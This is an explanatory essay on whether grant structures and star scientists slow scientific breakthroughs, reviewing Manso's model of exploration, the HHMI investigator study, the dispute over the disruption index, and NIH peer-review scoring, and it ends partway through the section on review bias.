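# Do funding structures and dominant scientists slow scientific breakthroughs?

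## What would show that institutions, and not a shortage of talent, slow discovery?

Government agencies and charities fund most academic research, awarding grants after other scientists have judged the proposals. Critics say this system slows discovery because it favours safe work and gives the leading figures in each field a lot of say over who else gets money. A rival explanation is that breakthroughs come from a few exceptionally able people, and that the number of such people in a field matters much more than the funding rules. If institutions are at fault, a funder could get more breakthroughs from existing scientists by changing its terms, but if talent is scarce, it would do better to find and train people. Researchers have tested parts of both explanations, mostly in the life sciences. Grantmakers in alignment research, the work of making AI systems reliably pursue the aims their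 developers or users intend, face the same choice with much less evidence.

### How a scientist gets money for research

A project grant pays for a specified piece of research over a fixed period. The standard project grant in American biomedicine is the R01, awarded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder in the field. The applicant describes the experiments in advance, and a study section, an NIH panel of scientists, scores the application through peer review, which means judgment by fellow specialists. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) puts the average R01 in 2007 at $225,000 a year in direct costs, for three to five years. To renew the grant, the scientist must apply again and show what the last award produced. Panels often want preliminary results before they will back a project, so many applicants propose work that is already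 well advanced.

Investigator funding supports a scientist rather than a project, usually for longer than a project grant and with freedom to change direction. The best-known American example is the investigator programme of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a non-profit. Its appointments typically last five years and are renewed at least once. When deciding on renewal, reviewers judge a handful of the scientist's best papers rather than checking progress against a list of promised experiments.

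A case retold by Azoulay and colleagues shows how much these details can matter. In 1980 Mario Capecchi, of the University of Utah, asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked the two that built on his earlier work. They advised him to drop the third, gene targeting in mammalian cells, because they thought the introduced DNA was very unlikely to find its matching sequence in the genome. The NIH funded the grant anyway, and Capecchi put nearly all his effort into the third project. Within four years he had strong evidence that it worked, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for it. In economists' terms, he chose exploration (trying an untested approach) over exploitation (continuing with one known to work), at the risk of losing his funding at renewal.

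Capecchi's story fits both explanations. The reviewers advised against the project that mattered, which counts against the institution. But the money came anyway, and Capecchi had the judgement and nerve to ignore the advice, as someone who believes talent is scarce would expect. Nobody collects the stories of scientists who ignored similar advice and failed.

### The limiting input

A field's limiting input is the one that would speed progress most if the field had a little more of it. Suppose a field has 100 able scientists, and its funding terms let each of them achieve half of what they could, for a total output of 50. Ten more scientists on the same terms would raise output to 55, and so would better terms that let the original 100 achieve 55% of their potential. Neither input is the bottleneck here, so the sensible choice is whichever improvement costs less. But if the field had laboratory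 places for only 80 people, ten more places would add a good deal and ten more scientists would add nothing. Real fields fall somewhere between these cases, and the limiting input can differ between fields or change as a field grows.

Institutions and the supply of talent also affect each other. A doctoral student who watches her supervisor spend months on grant applications may leave for industry, and ten years later the field looks short of talent because of its institutions. Evidence that a field lacks good people therefore doesn't rule out institutions as a cause. A shortage of talent can also weaken institutions, because peer review relies on able scientists, and a field with few of them will have weak review panels whatever its rules are.

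### What each explanation predicts

If institutions limit discovery, a scientist who moves from project grants to investigator funding should do more important work than she would have done on the old terms. Her record could also improve if talent is the limit, but largely because she would attract students and attention that a colleague would otherwise have had, leaving the field as a whole about where it was. Telling the two explanations apart therefore requires measuring the whole field's output as well as hers. Even a real gain might not come from the freedom or length of the award. Azoulay and colleagues, who compared HHMI investigators with similarly accomplished NIH grantees, name several other possible causes, including extra money, prestige that brings in citations, and the talented trainees who choose a famous laboratory.

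Economists have used another test, which is to track a subfield after a star scientist dies. Stars are the small elite that a study picks out by citations, funding, prizes or academy membership. If stars act as gatekeepers, the subfield should then gain outsiders, meaning scientists who had published little or nothing in it, and some of the outsiders' papers should prove important. If talent is the scarce input, nobody of the same quality is waiting to step in, and the loss should last. Both results can occur together, since a star's collaborators may do worse while newcomers do well, and then the answer depends on the combined effect.

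The institutional explanation also implies that reviewers reject the kind of work that later succeeds. Evidence for this would be unusual proposals consistently scoring worse than conventional ones that prove equally valuable. A few famous mistakes would prove little, because a panel that can fund only one application in five will reject good ones under any rules. The bias is hard to establish because many rejected projects are never carried out, so nobody learns what they would have found.

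If a shortage of talent slows discovery, adding able people to a field should increase its important output, even if the funding rules stay the same. If institutions limit the field, the newcomers would instead compete for the same grants and posts, and would mostly displace the people already there.

### Counting breakthroughs

All of these tests require a count of breakthroughs, which is usually based on citations. Older papers have had longer to collect citations, so researchers rank each paper only against others from the same year. A top-percentile paper is among the most cited 1% of its year. Such cutoffs can be lower than the word "breakthrough" suggests. Azoulay and colleagues found that a life sciences paper published in 1980 needed 98 citations to reach the top 5%, while one published in 2000 needed only 57. Many sound, useful but unremarkable papers must reach that level.

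Citations also reflect things other than discovery. Review articles collect many for reasons unrelated to originality (Azoulay and colleagues left them out), and a famous author's name may attract more. A less obvious problem is that the top 1% always holds 1% of papers. A percentile count can therefore compare scientists with one another, but it cannot show whether science as a whole is slowing down. If one group's share of top-percentile papers grows, another's must shrink, which makes it hard to tell whether new funding terms create discoveries or reshuffle them.

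Novelty measures can be calculated when a paper is published, before other scientists have had time to cite it. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (Ke, Pan and Mao, 2025) describes the most common method, which Uzzi and colleagues introduced in 2013. It scores every pair of journals in a paper's reference list by comparing how often the pair occurs across the literature with how often it would occur by chance. The 10th percentile of these scores, which reflects the paper's most unusual pairs, measures its novelty, and the middle of the range measures its conventionality. Other versions use pairs of keywords or chemicals instead of journals. In the evidence that Ke and colleagues review, novel papers do not draw markedly more citations at first but are more likely to become highly cited in the long run, so a study that counts citations too early will undervalue them. Novelty scores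 can also mislead, because an odd combination of sources may be worthless, and a paper that overturns a theory while citing only the field's usual journals will score as conventional.

The disruption index, also known as the CD index, uses citations to ask whether a paper replaced what came before it. For a given paper, let $N_F$ be the number of later papers that cite it and none of its references, $N_B$ the number that cite both it and at least one of its references, and $N_R$ the number that cite its references but not the paper itself. Then

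$$D = \frac{N_F - N_B}{N_F + N_B + N_R}$$

The score runs from −1, where later work always cites the paper together with its predecessors, to 1, where later work always cites it without them. The idea is that people will stop citing a paper's predecessors if it makes them unnecessary.

Chance differences in how a paper is cited can overwhelm what the disruption index is meant to capture. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, point out that a paper scores 0.33 if only three later papers count towards its score, two citing it alone and one citing it with its references. They also took the data behind a recent article that linked disruption to scientists' career age, and labelled the countries the article had left unnamed. Iraq and Nigeria ranked highest, with positive scores for 57.5% and 56% of their articles, compared with 26.9% for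 China. Local referencing habits are a much more plausible explanation for Iraq's rank than extraordinary inventiveness.

Simultaneous discoveries can also distort disruption scores, and *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, 2025) proposes a different measure to address this. In November 1974, two teams announced the same new particle in the same journal issue. Because their papers cited each other and later physicists cited both, each counted as the other's predecessor. *Machine learning rewrites the rules for measuring scientific disruption* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that the mutual citation moved both papers from within the top 4% of scores to the bottom 1%.

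The disruption index may still be partly useful under a more modest reading. In *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement*, Lin, Li and Wu (2025) argue that it measures whether a paper displaces its own most-cited reference, as light bulbs displaced candles, and not how innovative the paper is in absolute terms. Leibel and Bornmann (2023), in *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics?*, reviewed the index and its variants and found that some variants agree better than the original with other signs of disruptive work. They wanted more validation before anyone used these scores to evaluate research.

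### Has science become less disruptive?

The index became famous through a 2023 *Nature* paper in which Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported that papers and patents had become far less disruptive since the mid-twentieth century. In *Disruption eruption*, Curry and Waltman (2026) put the fall in the average score at around 90%.

The main objection is that the formula gives a perfect score of 1 to any paper with at least one citation and no recorded references, because $N_B$ and $N_R$ are then both zero. In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) found 972,161 papers with a score of 1 in the original analysis. A bug in the plotting software had left them out of the histograms, but they still counted in the averages. In SciSciNet, an open database the critics used in place of the proprietary Web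 of Science, 97% of the papers with a perfect score had no recorded references. The critics checked 100 of these papers at random and found that 93 did have reference lists, which the database had lost. Such entries become a smaller share of the record over time, so the average score falls as record-keeping improves. When the critics removed the perfect scores, the decline almost vanished for papers and shrank a good deal for patents.

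A few papers with no references can reverse a result, and the *Nature* result was not the only one at risk. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) re-ran a comparison in which review articles had looked less disruptive than the papers they reviewed (−0.001 against 0.018). Without the papers that had no references, which made up less than 2.5% of the data, the reviews were slightly more disruptive (−0.006 against −0.007).

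Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) respond in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* that the fault lies in the critics' database. About a fifth of the critics' sample is not research. It includes editorials, obituaries and 456 *For Dummies* guides, which are kinds of writing that don't cite sources. Of the critics' 100 test papers, 48 also appear in Web of Science, which correctly records the references for 45 of them. Park and colleagues then removed every paper without references from the critics' own database and still found that disruptiveness fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. With the critics' statistical model and the original data, the disruptiveness score fell by 0.082, nearly the gap between an average paper (0.040) and a Nobel-winning one (0.131).

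The last figure is the strongest part of the reply. The percentile figure is weaker than it looks, because most scores are so close to zero that a tiny change can move a paper a long way up or down the ranking. Statistical significance doesn't help much either, because almost any difference will be significant with more than 20 million papers.

A separate objection would hold even if the databases had no errors. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025) note in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* that reference lists have grown, from an average of 7 references per *Nature* article in 1970 to 51 in 2020. When an article has more references, more later papers cite one of them without citing the article itself. This raises $N_R$, which appears only in the denominator, so the score moves towards zero whatever the article contains. After adjusting for this in 7.8 million articles,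 Petersen and colleagues found that disruptiveness rose slightly from 2005 to 2015, but too little to matter for policy.

*Nature* published the critique and the reply together in August 2026. The critique now has a milder title, in which data faults "can partially drive" the decline. The critics' university, VUB in Brussels, still maintains that almost all of the decline disappears. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, describes the remaining decline as large. In October, Curry (2026) described the dispute in *Meta Morsels 3* as not yet fully resolved, with signs of a possible compromise. For now, the index is too sensitive to missing records and longer reference lists to support a claim about seventy years of science.

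Even if a decline were confirmed, its cause would still be unclear. The Economist notes separate evidence from productivity figures that technological progress has become more expensive. Bad funding rules, a shortage of able people, or harder problems could each produce that pattern. To tell these causes apart, researchers have to compare scientists who work under different conditions.

### Separating the programme from the people

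Such comparisons are prone to a selection effect, in which a programme's scientists do better because it picked better people, not because it changed what they did. HHMI's juries look for scientists who already have a high-impact paper of their own. These scientists would probably have done well on any terms, so a plain comparison with the average NIH grantee would overstate the programme's effect.

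Difference-in-differences is the standard partial remedy. It compares the change in an affected group with the change over the same period in a similar unaffected one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that scientists who win a long award published 4 top-percentile papers each in the years before it and 9 in the years after, while a comparison group went from 3 to 5. The winners' rise of 5 overstates the effect, since the comparison group also rose, by 2. The gap of 4 at the end overstates it too, since the winners began 1 ahead. The estimate is the difference between the two changes:

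$$(9 - 4) - (5 - 3) = 3$$

This removes any fixed advantage that the winners had from the start, but not a difference in trend. The method assumes that without the award both groups would have changed by the same amount, which is false if the jury is good at spotting people who would have improved faster anyway. It helps to check whether the groups were moving in parallel before the award, but a jury may know things about a candidate's next project that no publication record contains. Deaths are less open to this problem because no jury chooses when a scientist dies. If the death was unexpected, a subfield that lost its star and a similar one that did not should have been on much the same path until then.

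## Do scientists with long, flexible funding make more breakthroughs?

The case for investigator funding rests on the claim that scientists will avoid an untested idea if an early failure could end their funding. The economist Gustavo Manso built a formal model of this claim, then tested it with Pierre Azoulay and Joshua Graff Zivin on HHMI investigators.

### How the threat of losing money discourages exploration

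In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) models a worker who, in each of two periods, can either repeat a known method or try a new one. The new method is initially expected to do worse, but trying it reveals something about how good it is, which the worker can use in the second period.

Some invented numbers show how this applies to a grant. A scientist has a safe line of research that succeeds with probability 0.6 in each period, and each success is worth 1. She also has an idea for a new line, which works with probability 0.2. If it works, it is worth 1 in the first period and 3 in the second. If it fails, she goes back to the safe line. With funding assured for both periods, her expected results are

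$$\text{safe: } 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.20$$

$$\text{explore: } 0.2 \times (1 + 3) + 0.8 \times 0.6 = 1.28$$

so she should explore. Now suppose that a failure in the first period ends her funding:

$$\text{safe: } 0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.96$$

$$\text{explore: } 0.2 \times (1 + 3) = 0.80$$

The science hasn't changed, but she should now stay with the safe line. An explorer has an 80% chance of losing the second period, compared with 40% for someone who stays with the safe line.

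In this example, exploring becomes the better choice for her once the funder renews at least two-thirds of the scientists who fail. The funder loses less from a strict renewal rule than she does. If she fails and her money goes to a colleague with a safe line of research, the funder still gets 0.6 on average in the second period, while she gets none of it. With that 0.6 included, exploring is still worth 1.28 to the funder. The strict rule therefore discourages her from exploring, even though the funder would like her to.

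Guaranteed funding isn't enough if a scientist has to spend it on the project she proposed. If her new line of research fails, she has to keep working on it and gets nothing in the second period, so exploring is worth only 0.80 to her.

| Funding terms | Exploring | Staying safe |
|---|---|---|
| Assured for both periods, free to change direction | 1.28 | 1.20 |
| Ends after a failure | 0.80 | 0.96 |
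| Assured for both periods, tied to the proposed project | 0.80 | 1.20 |

In this example, a longer project grant would therefore not encourage her to explore unless it also let her change course. Azoulay and colleagues prove a general version of this in an appendix to their HHMI study. Any scientist who would explore under project funding would also explore if she could switch projects, but some scientists explore only if they can switch. She also needs to be able to tell after the first period whether the new line has worked. Otherwise, she cannot use the result to decide what to do next, and exploring is again worth 0.80.

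In Manso's own version, every success is worth the same, and what changes is the worker's estimate of how likely the new method is to succeed. Let $p_1$ be the known chance of success with the old method, $E[p_2]$ the expected chance with the new one, and $E[p_2 \mid S]$ the revised estimate after one success. When a success is worth 1 and a failure 0, his condition for exploring simplifies to

$$E[p_2] \geq \frac{p_1}{1 + (E[p_2 \mid S] - p_1)}$$

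If the old method succeeds 60% of the time, and one success with the new method would raise its estimated success rate to 90%, the worker should try the new method as long as its initial chance of success is at least 46%. The worker should therefore accept a chance of success up to 14 points lower in order to learn about the new method. Manso notes that accepting a larger drop is worthwhile when more periods remain in which to use a discovery, or when a whole team can benefit from it.

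In the model so far, the scientist always works hard. Manso's main results come from allowing for shirking, which is the usual reason for paying by results. The contract that best motivates exploration then tolerates early failure, or even rewards it, and pays well for later success. Someone who fails first and succeeds later should earn more than someone who does the reverse. The employer also has to commit to these terms in advance, because it may be tempted to end the contract after a bad first period.

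The threat of termination deters shirking, but it also pushes people towards conventional work. Either effect can be larger, so Manso does not rule out ending support early. José Luis Ricón, who writes the research blog Nintil, describes a 2015 model by Vilkkumaa and colleagues in which a funder gets the most breakthroughs by starting many projects and quickly stopping those that don't show promise. Ricón objects that the model treats the pool of projects as fixed. Scientists decide what to propose partly based on what a funder will support and for how long, so a funder known for stopping projects early may never receive proposals for projects that need time.

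Mario Capecchi faced the choice in Manso's model when he pursued gene targeting against his NIH reviewers' advice, since failure could have cost him his funding. When his grant came up for renewal in 1984, the reviewers began their critique with "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." His technique led to knockout mice, which biologists use to find out what individual genes do. But Manso's theory is about how scientists in general respond to such funding terms, and Capecchi's case doesn't show how many others in his position followed their reviewers' advice.

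### A lemonade stand in the laboratory

Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested the theory on paid volunteers at Harvard Business School. Each volunteer ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 periods, choosing its location, price and recipe from more than six million combinations. In a letter, the previous manager described a decent strategy for the business district and said he had never tried selling anywhere else. The best location was by the school, but it needed a different recipe and a lower price, so a volunteer who moved there without changing anything else would do badly at first.

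Ederer and Manso randomly assigned the volunteers to different pay schemes. One group received a fixed wage. Another received half of their profits from all 20 periods, which is ordinary pay for performance. A third received half of their profits from only the last 10 periods, so early losses did not reduce their pay. By the final period, about 80% of the third group were selling at the school, compared with 60% of the fixed-wage group and 40% of the pay-for-performance group.

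People in the fixed-wage group could also fail without losing pay, but they explored less systematically than those on the exploration contract. Only 55% of them kept careful notes of their choices and profits, compared with 82% of those on the exploration contract. This fits Manso's view that security has to come with a reward for eventual success. A lifetime grant that nobody ever reviewed would be closer to the fixed wage than to the exploration contract, which did best.

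Two more groups had the exploration contract, but their game would end after 10 periods if their profits were too low. In one group, only 45% of volunteers found the best location. In the other, Ederer and Manso paid about $2.50 to anyone whose game ended early, and 65% found it. Volunteers could reach the profit threshold without exploring, and Ederer and Manso acknowledge that the harm done by the threat depends heavily on where they set that threshold. A threshold that only explorers could reach might have encouraged exploration.

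Random assignment makes this good evidence that people respond to such contracts roughly as Manso predicted. It is much weaker evidence about science. A session lasted about an hour and paid $24 on average, and the experimenters designed the game so that exploration would pay off. In science, the established approach is sometimes the best one available. Huang, Jiang and Li (2025), in *Replication of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”*, registered a repeat of the experiment with at least 379 people in China and 144 in the United States. In March 2026 the registry still listed it as ongoing.

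### How HHMI's terms differ from those of an R01

HHMI's programme is close to the contract Manso recommends. Azoulay and colleagues compared the HHMI and R01 terms that applied to scientists whose careers took off in the 1990s.

| | R01 project grant | HHMI investigator programme |
|---|---|---|
| What it supports | a described project | a scientist, who may change direction |
| Length of a term | typically 3 to 5 years | 5 years for most; 3 or 7 for some, depending on academic rank |
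| First renewal | as demanding as any other | lenient |
| After a refusal | money stops | two more years of funding while the scientist looks for other support |
| Renewal process | at least three months, with a long list of accomplishments | six weeks, with five papers, a short research plan and an oral defence |
| Feedback | written comments of uneven quality | advice from an elite panel and annual meetings with other investigators |

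The data support the first review's reputation for leniency. HHMI ended 15.5% of appointments at the first review and 28.3% of the remainder at the second. Investigators' publication and citation counts made no detectable difference to the first decision but a clear difference to the second. Each additional top-percentile paper was associated with a 5.3-percentage-point increase in the chance of a second renewal, about twice the increase for an additional paper of any kind. These figures come from only 71 investigators at the first review and 60 at the second, but they match the theory well, because HHMI tolerated a slow start and then rewarded major results.

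The difference in length between R01 grants and HHMI appointments was smaller than it may sound. Azoulay and colleagues often treat three years as the typical R01 term, using grants that began between 1970 and 2002. Ricón objects that fewer than a tenth of R01s run for three years or less, and that such short grants were already uncommon when the study came out in 2011. HHMI's terms have also grown longer. *The troubles with peer review for allocating research funding* describes them as lasting seven years or more. Comparing today's R01s with today's HHMI appointments would therefore be a different test from the one Azoulay and colleagues ran.

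### Finding comparable scientists

Azoulay and colleagues studied 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed from 1993 to 1995, and followed their work until 2006. They compared this group with 393 scientists who had won one of five early-career prizes, such as the Pew and Searle scholarships. Elite juries also choose these winners for their promise rather than for a particular project. But the prizes are small, one-time awards (a Pew scholarship paid $60,000 a year for four years), so the winners still needed grants from the NIH or elsewhere to keep their laboratories running.

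Even this group was less accomplished than HHMI's recruits. Before appointment, the average HHMI investigator had 8.5 top-percentile papers, against 3.7 for the average prize winner, and had raised about $1.5 million from the NIH, against $1.1 million. The researchers therefore used a weighting method to make the groups more alike. They first estimated each scientist's probability of getting an HHMI appointment, based on publications as head of a laboratory, NIH funding, sex, degree, career age and type of laboratory. They then gave more weight to the prize winners who looked most like HHMI investigators. In one version, a prize winner with an estimated probability $p$ receives the weight

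$$w = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Someone with a 50% chance of appointment gets a weight of 1, while someone with a 10% chance gets a weight of 0.11. Azoulay and colleagues dropped four HHMI investigators who were so successful that no prize winner resembled them, and 45 prize winners who had almost no chance of appointment. This left 69 investigators and 348 prize winners.

Their preferred difference-in-differences estimate uses this weighting to match the comparison group more closely. It measures how each scientist's output changed between 1986–1994 and 1998–2006, then compares the changes in the two groups.

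### What happened after appointment

Azoulay and colleagues published the final study in the *RAND Journal of Economics* in 2011. Their preferred estimates in the revised working paper are that appointment increased a scientist's output of papers by 39%, of papers among the most-cited 5% by 55%, and of papers among the most-cited 1% by about 96%. The size of the effect depends a good deal on the method. In the table below, all figures except those in the last column are the study's coefficients converted into percentages.

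| Extra output of HHMI investigators | Simple comparison | Weighted comparison | Change over time, unweighted | Change over time, weighted (preferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | 52% | 26% | 19% | 39% |
| Top 5% | 108% | 62% | 34% | 55% |
| Top 1% | 162% | 94% | 44% | 96% |

Every method gives a larger effect for the most cited papers than for papers in general, as we would expect if the programme encouraged ambitious work. But the estimates are imprecise because there are so few scientists. The standard error of the 96% estimate implies a 95% confidence interval of about 23% to 215%, which includes the 44% from the unweighted method.

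Subtracting the papers published before appointment from the career totals, using raw averages, leaves roughly 12.5 later top-percentile papers for each HHMI investigator and 4.2 for each prize winner. HHMI investigators therefore produced about 3 times as many of these papers as prize winners after appointment, compared with 2.3 times as many before. Their lead grew, but most of it existed before HHMI funded them.

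With the prize winners weighted, the two groups' output stayed close for about three years after appointment, and HHMI's investigators pulled ahead only after four or five. Manso's theory predicts such a delay, because exploration takes time to produce results. The researchers also interviewed eight current and former investigators. Some had waited until their first renewal to branch out, while others had moved quickly to a new disease, model organism or even discipline.

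If the programme encouraged risk, it should also have produced more failures. Azoulay and colleagues counted a paper as a "flop" if it was cited less than the scientist's least-cited paper from before the appointment, after adjusting for year of publication. HHMI investigators published 35% more flops than the prize winners. Azoulay and colleagues emphasise this result because, if the programme had merely picked brilliant people, there would be no obvious reason for them to publish more flops.

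The extra flops are weaker evidence of risk-taking than they seem, because HHMI investigators also published more papers, and a scientist who publishes more will have more flops even if she takes no extra risks. In the weighted comparison, they published about 26% more papers and had 31% more flops, so the share of their papers that flopped hardly differed. The raw averages were nearly equal, at 3.5 flops for each HHMI investigator and 3.4 for each prize winner, and the larger gap appears only after statistical adjustment. A flop can also be a respectable paper. The worst-cited early paper by Iva Greenwald, an HHMI investigator at Columbia University, ranked near the middle by citations, so a later one at the 50th percentile counted as a flop. When the researchers instead applied the same cutoff to everyone, counting papers in the bottom quarter by citations, they found no statistically significant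 difference.

The evidence that investigators changed topics is more direct. PubMed, the main database of biomedical papers, tags each paper with keywords from a standard list. Azoulay and colleagues measured how many of the keywords on a scientist's later papers had already appeared on the earlier ones, and this overlap was about 10% lower for HHMI investigators. Journals from a wider range of fields cited the investigators' later work. Their keywords were also slightly newer, by about 3%, or seven months on an average keyword age of 23 years, but this difference isn't statistically significant in the unweighted before-and-after comparison. Azoulay and colleagues consider these measures less open to the objection that HHMI's money simply increased output. But a growing laboratory with more students may well take on new subjects anyway, so the change of topics could partly reflect laboratory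 size.

HHMI investigators also applied for fewer R01s, averaging 3.2 applications between 2003 and 2008 compared with 5.1 for the prize winners, and NIH panels gave their applications worse scores. Azoulay and colleagues take this as a sign that NIH review discourages exploration. Another explanation they mention is that people with secure HHMI money put less effort into their applications.

### Did HHMI change these scientists or choose better ones?

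HHMI did not appoint investigators at random, and Azoulay and colleagues had no data on the candidates it narrowly turned down, who would have made a much better comparison group than prize winners. The jury gave only letter grades, not continuous scores, so the researchers also could not compare candidates just above and just below a cut-off. Their result therefore depends on how well the weighting accounts for what the jury saw.

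Ricón doubts that the statistical model captures enough of what HHMI's jury considers. The jury looks closely at each shortlisted candidate's work and plans, while the model uses only counts of papers and grants and a few personal details. The model explains little of who was chosen, with a pseudo-R² (a rough measure of fit from 0 to 1) of 0.16, and Ricón doubts that the rest was chance. He also points out that the best HHMI investigator ended the period with 144 top-percentile papers and the best prize winner with 38, although there were more than five times as many prize winners. If the two groups had been close in ability, he would have expected the larger one to include the most successful scientist.

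Ricón compares the problem to picking fund managers. Among the 100 funds with the best returns over the past five years, some have skilled managers and others have been lucky, and their records look the same. Over the next five years, the lucky ones will fall back towards the average, an effect called regression to the mean. Weighting the comparison group of prize winners by their past hits could have the same effect, because it gives the most weight to those with the best records, including some who were lucky. If HHMI's jury was better at recognising skill, the prize winners' output would decline and that of HHMI's investigators would not, even if the award made no difference. Ricón notes that the prize winners' output of highly cited papers did decline, and that the study doesn't explain why.

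Regression to the mean could help explain why the weighted estimate (96%) is so much larger than the unweighted one (44%). Ricón prefers the smaller figure, partly because he believes Azoulay and colleagues consider the weighted method more vulnerable to trends that began before appointment, but they argue the opposite. HHMI's investigators had been doing unusually well just before their appointments, and some of that was probably temporary, so an unweighted comparison tends to understate the award's effect. Weighting is meant to correct for this by comparing them with prize winners who were also on a good run. If the prize winners' run owed more to luck than the investigators' did, 44% is too low and 96% is too high. And if the jury could spot people who were about to improve, even 44% may be too high.

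The study gives several reasons to doubt that HHMI simply picked scientists who were already inclined to explore. Before appointment, the two groups worked on similarly novel topics and were cited by a similar range of journals. Early-career prize juries draw on the same sort of senior scientists as HHMI's, and according to the study, one jury is probably not much better than another at spotting people who want to branch out. Explorers could not easily have selected themselves either, because universities nominated the candidates at the time and each had only a few places.

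The similarity in earlier topics is the most useful of these replies. The comparison of juries is less convincing, since prize juries choose scientists in the first two years of their independent careers, when it is hard to separate their work from their mentors'. HHMI's jury saw several more years of evidence and should have chosen better even if the same people had sat on both panels. As for nominations, Ricón replies that universities know what HHMI likes and can put forward their most creative people. (Candidates now apply directly, so a new study would not have even this safeguard.)

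The gap opened only after a delay, which gives some further support to the idea that the award changed what people did. If HHMI had mainly caught scientists during a hot streak, or if the prize winners had stopped being lucky, the gap should have appeared fairly soon. A project begun after appointment would take several years to produce a widely cited paper. But the delay could also be explained by a jury that was good at picking scientists who would still be improving ten years later, and Azoulay and colleagues accept that they cannot rule this out.

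### Freedom, money or better students?

Even if HHMI did cause a large part of the gain, its bigger budgets could be the reason, rather than freedom and patience. Ricón puts the support at around $1 million per investigator a year, several times the average R01 grant. The appointment covers the scientist's salary, and a typical group has 10 to 25 students, postdoctoral researchers and technicians. With that much extra money, a scientist could publish more under almost any funding terms.

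HHMI investigators published no more papers per dollar than NIH-funded scientists, a result in favour of ordinary grants that HHMI's admirers do not usually mention. Azoulay and colleagues, who report it, argue that papers per dollar is a poor measure if really creative ideas are scarce and more money does not produce many more of them. That may be true, but it complicates the wider case for reform, because funders would then need to know whether better terms would draw more creative ideas out of ordinary scientists, and they cannot learn that from a study of an elite. The study also gives no estimate of how many top-percentile papers the same money would have produced if the NIH had spread it over more R01s, which is what a funder would most like to know.

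Prestige is easier to rule out as the source of the extra citations. In separate work, Azoulay, Toby Stuart and Yanbo Wang checked whether investigators' earlier papers gained citations after their HHMI appointment. HHMI's money and freedom could not have improved papers that were already published, so any increase would have to come from the scientist's new status. They found only a very modest increase.

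Students' choice of laboratory is a bigger problem. The 73 HHMI investigators trained 83 people who later won early-career prizes, or 1.1 each, while the 393 prize winners trained 90, or 0.2 each. Azoulay and colleagues think talented young researchers with a taste for exploration probably choose to join HHMI laboratories. If so, part of the investigators' gain came at the expense of other laboratories, and a study of individual scientists cannot measure how much.

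Collaboration, by contrast, could make the comparison understate the programme's effect. Of the 73 HHMI investigators, 59 had worked with at least one of the prize winners, and working with an HHMI laboratory may have improved the prize winners' own research. Nobody has measured the size of these influences in this sample, so their combined effect is unknown.

The study concludes that the incentives are the most likely explanation. The late divergence and the changes of topic both fit that view, but bigger budgets and better students could have produced the same patterns. The study is fairly good evidence that an HHMI appointment as a whole helped strong scientists do more influential work, but much weaker evidence that any particular part of it did. A funder that copied only the five-year term, without the money, the advice or the freedom to change projects, would have little reason to expect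 the same result.

### Could a larger programme do the same?

HHMI had about 250 investigators when Ricón wrote, a tiny fraction of the number of scientists who depend on the NIH. Azoulay and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to less exceptional applicants. A plausible reason, based on Manso's model, is that freedom to explore is worth having only if the scientist's new ideas are good enough. If the new line in the earlier example worked with probability 0.1 instead of 0.2, exploring would yield 0.94 even with funding assured, well below the 1.20 from keeping to the safe line. Patient funding would do no harm to a scientist who recognised this and kept to the safe line, but it could waste a lot of money on one who overrated her ideas.

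Expansion would also strain HHMI's advice, the part of the programme that is hardest to buy. It comes from leading scientists who give up their time to read the work and question the investigators in person. A programme ten times the size would need far more of that time, and the authors expect that the quality of the advice might fall. The NIH also faces political limits. It has to spread money across many institutions, including less famous ones, and it can defend a decision to Congress more easily if it has judged a project rather than a person.

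Azoulay called the study "the first word on the topic, not the last" when the first draft appeared, and told MIT News that he was not suggesting the NIH should turn into HHMI. He also said that the right mix of exploration and exploitation was still an open question, since much of the public benefit of science comes from people who refine other people's discoveries.

Reformers have sometimes applied the HHMI result more widely than the evidence supports. *‘Science by consensus’ impedes scientific creativity and progress*, a proposal to replace much of the peer review of biomedical grants, cites the result in support of funding scientists on their track records, and adds that its scheme would cover a broader base of scientists. The HHMI evidence doesn't extend to that broader group. A funder could test whether HHMI's terms would help those scientists by offering the terms to some qualified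 applicants at random and comparing their results with those of the applicants who missed out. Azoulay and Ricón both want funders to use randomised trials of this kind.

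## Do grant reviewers penalise risky and novel work?

Many biomedical researchers say that NIH panels push them to play safe, as the scientist in Manso's model does. They may be right, or they may be blaming reviewers for rejecting ideas that weren't very good. The evidence comes from experiments with small grant competitions and from NIH records of more than 100,000 grants.

### How a study section ranks applications

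*Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) describes how the NIH handled R01 applications during its study period, 1980 to 2015. Each application went to a study section, a panel of reviewers that covered its topic. The reviewers considered the importance of the question, how innovative the project was, whether the approach would work, the scientist's qualifications, and whether her institution could support the research. By 2012, panel members were scoring applications from 1 (exceptional) to 9 (poor). *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2012) explains that most funding decisions rested on a simple average of the members' scores.

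The NIH also gave each application a percentile, which ranked it against everything else the same study section had reviewed that year, with lower percentiles being better. Each of the NIH's 27 institutes and centres then funded applications in order until its money ran out. Institute directors could make exceptions but rarely did, according to *Big names or big ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015). In 2013 only 14% of applications succeeded.

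Averaging reviewers' scores makes sense if they are all estimating the same quality with some random error, because the errors partly cancel out. It works less well when reviewers disagree and the funder can fund only a few applications. Suppose three reviewers score two proposals on the NIH's scale, and the institute can fund anything with an average of 2.0 or better.

| | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Reviewer 3 | Average | Average without the worst score |
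|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional proposal | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Unusual proposal | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2.33 | 1.00 |

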